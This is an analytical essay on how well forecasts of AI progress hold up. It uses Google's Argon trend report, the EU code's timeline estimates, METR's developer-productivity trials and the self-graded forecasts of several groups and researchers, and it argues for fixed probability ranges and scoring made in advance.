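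More compute is a plausible explanation for Argon's result. Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). According to figures from the Argon report cited in the same article, AI produces over 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated guidance or contributions from people.

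The 88% figure is weaker evidence against a speed-up than it may seem, because it measures how often people are involved, not how much time AI saves them. If an engineer corrects an AI's work twice and finishes in an hour what used to take a day, her code change still counts toward the 88%.

The share of Google's code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from nearly 44% in April to 91% in September. If that had made research much faster, the index should eventually rise faster too. But a model released in October depends on months of earlier research, so the effects of heavier AI use over the summer might not show up in the index until the following year.

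### When does a trend line become a forecast?

A trend line can show a developer when something unusual has happened. If Google's models usually land close to the line and one lands far above it, staff should look for the cause and perhaps run extra safety tests. The line is useful even if nobody knows why progress has been steady.

Developers can't tell from the trend line what caused a surprisingly high score, or from one such score whether progress will stay faster. Suppose a developer's index normally rises by 14 points a year. A one-off increase in spending might lift the next model 4 points above the old line, after which progress continues at the old rate. If AI has instead doubled the pace of research, a model released three months later will be 3.5 points above the line, which is almost the same gap. After a year, the gap will be 14 points in the second case and still 4 in the first,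 but by then the developer may have several much more capable models.

Gradual acceleration is even harder to detect. Epoch AI tests its method on a simple case in which progress speeds up at a single moment, but notes that real accelerations might be more continuous. An overall index can also miss a specific danger, because a model could become much better at hacking while its average score across many subjects stayed on the trend line.

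To turn the trend into a forecast, Google would have to write down the expected score and a range before testing the model. It might say that it is 80% sure the next model will score between 160 and 166. A score of 169 would be a miss, and after a few years Google could calculate how often its ranges contained the actual score. Without a range fixed beforehand, staff can decide afterwards that a high score was within normal variation. They can also choose a starting date or a set of benchmarks that makes the fit look better.

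Such a forecast should already account for compute. Google knows roughly how much compute it plans to use before a training run begins, much as OpenAI did when it used compute to predict GPT-4's loss. If extra compute explains Argon's score, Google could have predicted much of the departure from the trend. An explanation offered only after the result is less convincing, just as investors should be wary of an executive who blames outside events for every missed target.

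### Do Google's two accounts conflict?

In an interview published by the Financial Times on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and faster releases. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, explains that AI systems now help researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu said that people would continue to oversee this process, and he did not claim that it runs on its own.

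This and the Argon report can both be true, because AI can contribute a great deal to progress without making it faster than before. Suppose a lab's index rises by 14 points every year. As the easier improvements run out, its researchers could manage only 10 points this year by themselves, and AI help supplies the other 4. AI is then responsible for more than a quarter of the year's progress, which an executive could fairly call a major factor, even though the trend line hasn't changed.

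The two statements also cover somewhat different periods. The report came out in October, while Kavukcuoglu spoke after Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. However, the number of releases is weak evidence of the pace of research. The four models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a company can release several versions of a model without making several separate advances.

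The accounts are harder to reconcile on Argon itself. If Kavukcuoglu's "recent gains" include Argon's above-trend score, he and the report give different main reasons for it. They could differ only in emphasis, since AI tools may have helped Google use its extra compute better.

There was also an incentive to make each statement. If Google had found a substantial acceleration, it might have had to apply stronger safeguards under its own framework. An executive whose company is competing for customers and researchers has a reason to stress that its AI is helping to build the next generation of AI. These incentives don't show that either statement is false, but they are good reasons to ask for numbers.

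Google could test the compute explanation with its own records. Suppose past models show that ten times as much compute adds 8 points to the index and a year of better methods adds 6. A model with the usual tenfold increase should then gain 14 points in a year. With 30 times as much compute, it should gain about 18, so the additional compute would explain a gain 4 points above the trend. If the model gained 18 points with only ten times as much compute, the extra 4 would need another explanation, and AI's help with research would be an obvious candidate.

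Even that calculation wouldn't separate AI's ideas from people's. To do that, Google could pick some research projects at random, have those teams use AI tools from a year earlier, and compare how long they took with similar projects that used current tools. Researchers would probably dislike having to use the older tools, and a large trial could delay the company's work. A small trial on routine projects would still be better evidence than the share of code AI writes. Before the trial began, Kavukcuoglu and the report's writers could each predict how much faster the teams with current tools would be.

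### What the European code asks for

Google might already have to make one relevant forecast under the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed it. Its safety and security chapter asks developers of the most capable models to define risk levels, called systemic risk tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do.

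For these tiers, signatories must estimate when they "reasonably foresee that they will have a model that exceeds" the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. They may give "time ranges or probability distributions", and may draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other developers. They must justify their estimates and describe their assumptions and uncertainties.

This is more than most companies have volunteered, but the wording allows estimates that nobody could score. A developer could write that it expects to reach the next tier in one to four years without saying whether it is 50% or 95% sure. "Reasonably foresee" doesn't specify a probability either, so a cautious company might include anything with a 10% chance while another includes only what it thinks likely. A probability distribution avoids this problem. If a company gives a 20% chance of reaching a tier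 within one year and 50% within two, an official can check the first forecast after twelve months.

The code doesn't explicitly require companies to compare old estimates with what happened. They must review their safety frameworks at least once a year to check whether the framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. They must also keep the framework up to date and record how and why they changed it. A company whose estimated date has passed would therefore have to replace that date, but it could do so without calculating how accurate its estimates have been.

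Outsiders may not see the estimates. Signatories send their full frameworks to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information. No signatory appears to have published a full set of the timeline estimates.

The AI Office could do the scoring itself. Every signatory to the code must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If six companies gave one-year probabilities for all four, the office would have 24 forecasts to score each year. Many would be correlated, because advances spread quickly between developers. The companies would still decide for themselves when they had reached a tier, but the office could ask outside testers to check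 a sample of those decisions.

The AI Office could start with OpenAI, whose Astra model reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking in 2026. If OpenAI treated that threshold as a risk tier under the code, it should already have given the office an estimate of when one of its models would reach that tier, and officials could look up the estimated date.

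## How AI safety research groups grade their forecasts

AI safety research groups tend to publish more of their forecasts than AI developers do, and several have graded them in public. In 2025 METR tested whether programmers could judge AI's effect on their own work. The programmers thought AI tools had saved them 20% of their time, but their work had taken 19% longer with the tools. METR no longer treats that slowdown as current. Since then, most forecasters have instead underestimated AI. Many of their errors had the same cause, so they are weaker evidence of overconfidence than the same number of independent errors would be.

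### Programmers who thought AI had saved them time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's trial with 16 programmers. They had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and help improve). Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

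The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result, and offered them more money for closer guesses.

| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | 39% shorter |
| 54 machine learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Programmers, before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Programmers, after the study | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The programmers were wrong about whether AI would help, but they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

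Taking part in the study hardly changed the programmers' minds, probably because each did a task only once, with or without AI, and couldn't see how long it would have taken the other way. The store managers who misremembered their rankings could have looked them up, but the programmers had no such record until METR compared the times. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster.

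The programmers presumably hoped the tools would help, so their error could be optimism bias. The economists had less reason to hope, yet their forecasts were further off. They may have trusted the published evidence, since two earlier experiments on coding tasks had found speed-ups of 21% and 56%. None of the forecasts in METR's table included a range, so the trial can't show whether the forecasters were overconfident.

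Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other kinds of programming. The programmers they studied knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were old and averaged more than a million lines of code. AI might have helped a lot with a small new project or unfamiliar code.

### Why the 19% slowdown is out of date

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

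| Group | Effect of AI on completion time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning programmers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New programmers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later estimates point to a speed-up, but the interval around each includes zero. METR thinks they understate the speed-up, because the programmers who expected most from AI were the least willing to take part. Some refused to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

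Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The trial will measure an average saving of 20% if she submits all ten, but only 5% if she holds back the two with the 80% saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to allow for the missing tasks and programmers. It estimated a speed-up of about 20%, but used values deliberately chosen to favor AI.

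METR concluded that AI was probably speeding up programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, though it could not say by how much. It is considering running shorter experiments with higher pay, and assigning tasks instead of letting programmers choose them. Assigning tasks would solve part of the selection problem, but it would lose the original trial's main strength, which was that people were doing their real work.

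### Asking the workers instead

A survey avoids the problem of people who refuse to work without AI, but it relies on the kind of judgment that proved unreliable in the first trial. METR had criticized Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, and in early 2026 it ran a larger and more detailed one, asking 349 technical workers how AI had changed both their speed and the value of their work (METR, 2026). The two can differ, since a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week without adding much to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median answers to three differently worded questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much.

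METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group it examined. METR weakly favors the explanation that they knew about the 2025 trial and made their estimates more realistic. If so, this is a rare case of people correcting their beliefs about themselves because of a published score. But the staff may have adjusted too far, or their work may be harder to speed up with AI.

The largest claims look inflated. Seven people gave answers of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could find public work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually enthusiastic about AI.

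The median respondent also forecast a value gain of 2.5 times for March 2027. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether their forecasts match their later impressions. The forecasts and the impressions could both still be wrong, so METR would also need to measure their actual work.

### The authors of *AI 2027* grade themselves

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI takes over coding and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent within about a year. They included many dated predictions so that people could check the scenario. In February 2026, their forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, graded the predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The group estimated that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, or about eight months of the scenario's progress per year.

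| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real coding problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

The overall figure depends on how the group combined its results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. To keep those from dominating, the group averaged within each category first, which gave a pace of 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group's choice is reasonable, but forecasters who use this method should choose the weights before they see the results.

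An error in one of the original scenario's graphs made another result ambiguous. The graph showed how the length of coding tasks that AI could complete would grow. AI progressed at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central version of the group's actual model.

The grading also led the AI Futures Project to change one of its own estimates. It had written *AI 2027* before METR published its first trial, and it later acknowledged that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up software research in early 2025. Its corrected estimate of the speedup in late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of that year.

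The same people wrote the scenario, graded it and decided which vague passages had come true. They did publish their figures in a spreadsheet and admit several misses. One miss was the prediction that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. They now put the lead at zero to two months. A reader asked how they could grade that prediction without naming the leading company.

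The 65% figure doesn't show that the authors were overconfident. They chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, but their median dates were later. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still see an even chance that human-level AI won't arrive before 2030. That forecaster would expect real events to move more slowly than a scenario set in 2027.

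Later data put actual progress closer to the scenario's pace. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) added a note to the grading that put it at about 75% of that pace. By August the group's estimate was 70% to 90%, but the group had also dropped some older predictions from the comparison, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. Revenue was far ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. By Todd's account, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

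### Dates that keep moving

The AI Futures Project also publishes forecasts with probabilities attached and revises them every few months. In 2025 it moved its predicted dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives forecasts for the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's first-listed author, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

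The group's forecasts changed much more in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, Kokotajlo had made the earliest forecast in the group, a 50% chance that AI would surpass teams of the best human researchers before 2029. By November, all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027.

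The group revised its forecasts quickly and explained why, as a feedback loop should lead forecasters to do. But it moved its dates by more than a year because of one rough measurement of one company. METR's estimate was very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

A forecaster who uses her evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because if she expects to move her date earlier next month, she should move it now. All three of the group's 2026 updates moved its dates earlier, which could mean that it was reacting too slowly. But three updates are too few to be sure, especially since they responded to the same acceleration.

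The November forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it will be impossible to score if AI companies or governments slow development.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

A survey by the AI Digest kept forecasting separate from scoring. Sage, the organization that ran the survey, wrote the questions and determined the correct answers, and 421 people made forecasts. Most respondents had a few years' experience in AI, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Epoch AI analyzed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

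The median forecasts of AI test scores were mostly close, but the forecast for Cybench, a hacking test, was too low. This was partly because many respondents expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of attracting scrutiny.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official danger ratings in four areas. These forecasts matter most for safety, but their outcomes depended on OpenAI's own decisions.

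| Area | Increase in rating | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Acting autonomously | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The three settled forecasts have a Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three related questions are weak evidence, but the weapons forecast shows a misunderstanding. Many respondents pointed out that AI would struggle to invent new kinds of threat. But OpenAI's definition also covered AI that gave meaningful help to someone with basic training, which the respondents had thought unlikely.

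The largest miss was on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But revenue grew nearly fivefold from there, and many forecasters expected it to double or triple, so even with the right starting figure they would have forecast at most $19.2 billion.

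Respondents also overestimated some outcomes, including progress on SWE-bench Verified. They thought that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests collecting more data on AI's effects in the real world, where forecasters had fewer trends to work from. The AI Digest has since run a survey for 2026.

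### Ajeya Cotra's ten tasks for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in that survey. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reported that she had been too optimistic about AI's test scores and far too pessimistic about its revenue. She published new forecasts in January 2026. They included five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five she gave about a 20% chance. She scored them early, in August, with help from the AI models Fable and Sol (Planned Obsolescence (2026)).

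| Area | Easier task (80%) | By August | Harder task (20%) | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon like a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a short film good enough for a festival | Not done |
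| Making games | Make a simple visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal or conference | Arguable |

Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her probabilities may still turn out to be well calibrated. They imply that AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by 31 December, which looks quite possible from the table. That result would give her a Brier score of 0.16, the score she should expect if her probabilities are right. The score doesn't reflect some of the evidence that progress was faster than she thought, because a task completed in March counts the same as one completed in December.

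Several outcomes were hard to judge even though Cotra had written the questions herself. At first she considered the question about a mathematics paper settled, because AI had solved more than a dozen open problems. Then people pointed out that an AI might prove a theorem without being able to explain it well enough for a journal. She decided that AI had met the prediction "in spirit", since she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. The models helping her also gave different answers on whether an AI had organized a birthday party. Fable answered that this had probably happened somewhere without anyone reporting it, while Sol answered that it probably hadn't.

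The wording of one task also changed. In January the AI had to match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, while the version scored in August specified a top player with 50 hours of practice. AI had not reached either level, so the change did not affect the result, but an outside scorer working from the January text would have prevented any doubt.

Cotra did not automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events, such as the 10% chance she had given to near-full automation of AI research in 2026. She had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI, so early success on them could make AI seem closer to doing everything else than it is.

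Her record will still be more informative than a count of hits and misses. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It gives a reason for every verdict and notes that its misses were more often wrong about timing than direction. But it attached no probabilities to the predictions, so its 48% hit rate can't show whether it was well calibrated.

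### A forecast that missed in both directions

On 5 August 2026 FutureSearch, a company that uses AI to make forecasts, predicted when Google would release Gemini 4. Its median date was 15 June 2027, with an 80% range from 15 March 2027 to 15 February 2028. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026, 69 days after the forecast and five months before the range began. FutureSearch had put the chance of a release by 15 March 2027 at only 10%.

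FutureSearch's *Google in the Post-Jeff Dean, Post-Demis Hassabis Era* (2026) explains the reasoning behind its forecast. Google had started the main training run in late July, and the author expected it to take at least a hundred days, followed by months of further training and a 30-day government review. The forecast date seemed late to the author, a former Google employee, who reran the forecast with more favorable assumptions, but the median barely moved.

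An earlier mistake had influenced the forecast. In June, FutureSearch predicted that Google would release a smaller model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, around 1 July, with an 80% range ending on 6 August. Google scrapped and rebuilt the model, and Argon came out first. The author concluded that delays were normal at Google, then expected too long a delay for Gemini 4. American intelligence analysts may have similarly overcorrected after they underestimated Iraq's nuclear program in 1990.

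One forecast was too early and the other too late, so neither optimism nor pessimism about Google explains both errors. The two misses suggest that FutureSearch's 80% ranges were too narrow, because reliable ranges would both miss only 4% of the time if the errors were independent. They don't prove it, since most of the other forecasts in the same article haven't come due. FutureSearch kept its August reasoning online and marked the grade above it, so readers can see where it went wrong.

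### Who expected too little?

Todd compared forecasts from several groups over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders somewhat overestimated it.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem around 2054 (median) | AI solved one in September 2026 |
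| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Todd | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September |
| AI company leaders | Various events within six months | Typically took six to 18 months |

Todd says the leaders were only a little too optimistic. That is fair compared with researchers who were wrong by almost three decades, but an event that takes 18 months instead of six has still taken three times as long as predicted. A company that scheduled its safety work around such a forecast would be ready a year early, which is much better than being late, though an investor who relied on the same forecast might mind the delay.

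Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on overall employment and economic output by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high, though the result should fall inside his range.

These comparisons mostly use medians, which don't show whether people were overconfident. Someone who forecast 32% on FrontierMath with a range of 10% to 95% would have guessed too low without being overconfident. Two of the five results fell outside Todd's ranges, but five forecasts are too few to show whether Todd was overconfident.

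In her 2026 forecasts, Cotra gave a median of $110 billion for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. Her median looks too low, because OpenAI and Anthropic together had nearly reached it by July. But a result of $200 billion would still fall well within her 60% range.

### When one fast year spoils every forecast

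Todd traces many of his errors to a single judgment. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so his forecasts on different subjects were too low.

Benchmark scores are especially likely to move together. Epoch AI notes that the survey's five are correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying ability. A better model can raise all five scores, and it may also raise revenue if customers pay more for it.

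A bad year is hard to interpret because the errors in it may share a cause. Suppose a forecaster gives ten 80% ranges every year. If her ranges are well calibrated and her errors are independent, she will miss six or more about once in 157 years. But suppose AI moves unusually fast or slowly in one year out of five, and she misses 70% of the results in those years and 7.5% in the others. Her ranges are still well calibrated, because she misses 20% over the long run, but she will miss six or more in about one year in six.

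A year of fast AI progress also affects which group looks most skilled. People who predicted the fastest progress will do well, even if some of them always predict fast progress. If AI had slowed down after 2024, the same forecasts might have put superforecasters ahead of company leaders. Todd's ranking is therefore good evidence about who was right over these 18 months, but much weaker evidence about whose forecasts to trust for the next 18 months.

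To solve this problem, forecasters need results from more years and questions whose answers depend on different things. More questions about test scores would do little to help. The 2025 survey's question about public opinion was useful partly because respondents' error on it was in the opposite direction from their error on revenue.

Forecasters can also predict the overall pace of AI progress separately from the test scores it affects. In January, Cotra predicted that the best score on Epoch AI's overall capability index would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026. She calculated that a score of 169 would correspond to about 85% on FrontierMath, but guessed that the actual FrontierMath score would be about 80%. At the end of the year, forecasters who do this can check whether they predicted the pace of AI correctly and whether they understood what that pace would mean for each test. If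 they also gave a range for the index, a single fast year would count as one miss instead of ten.
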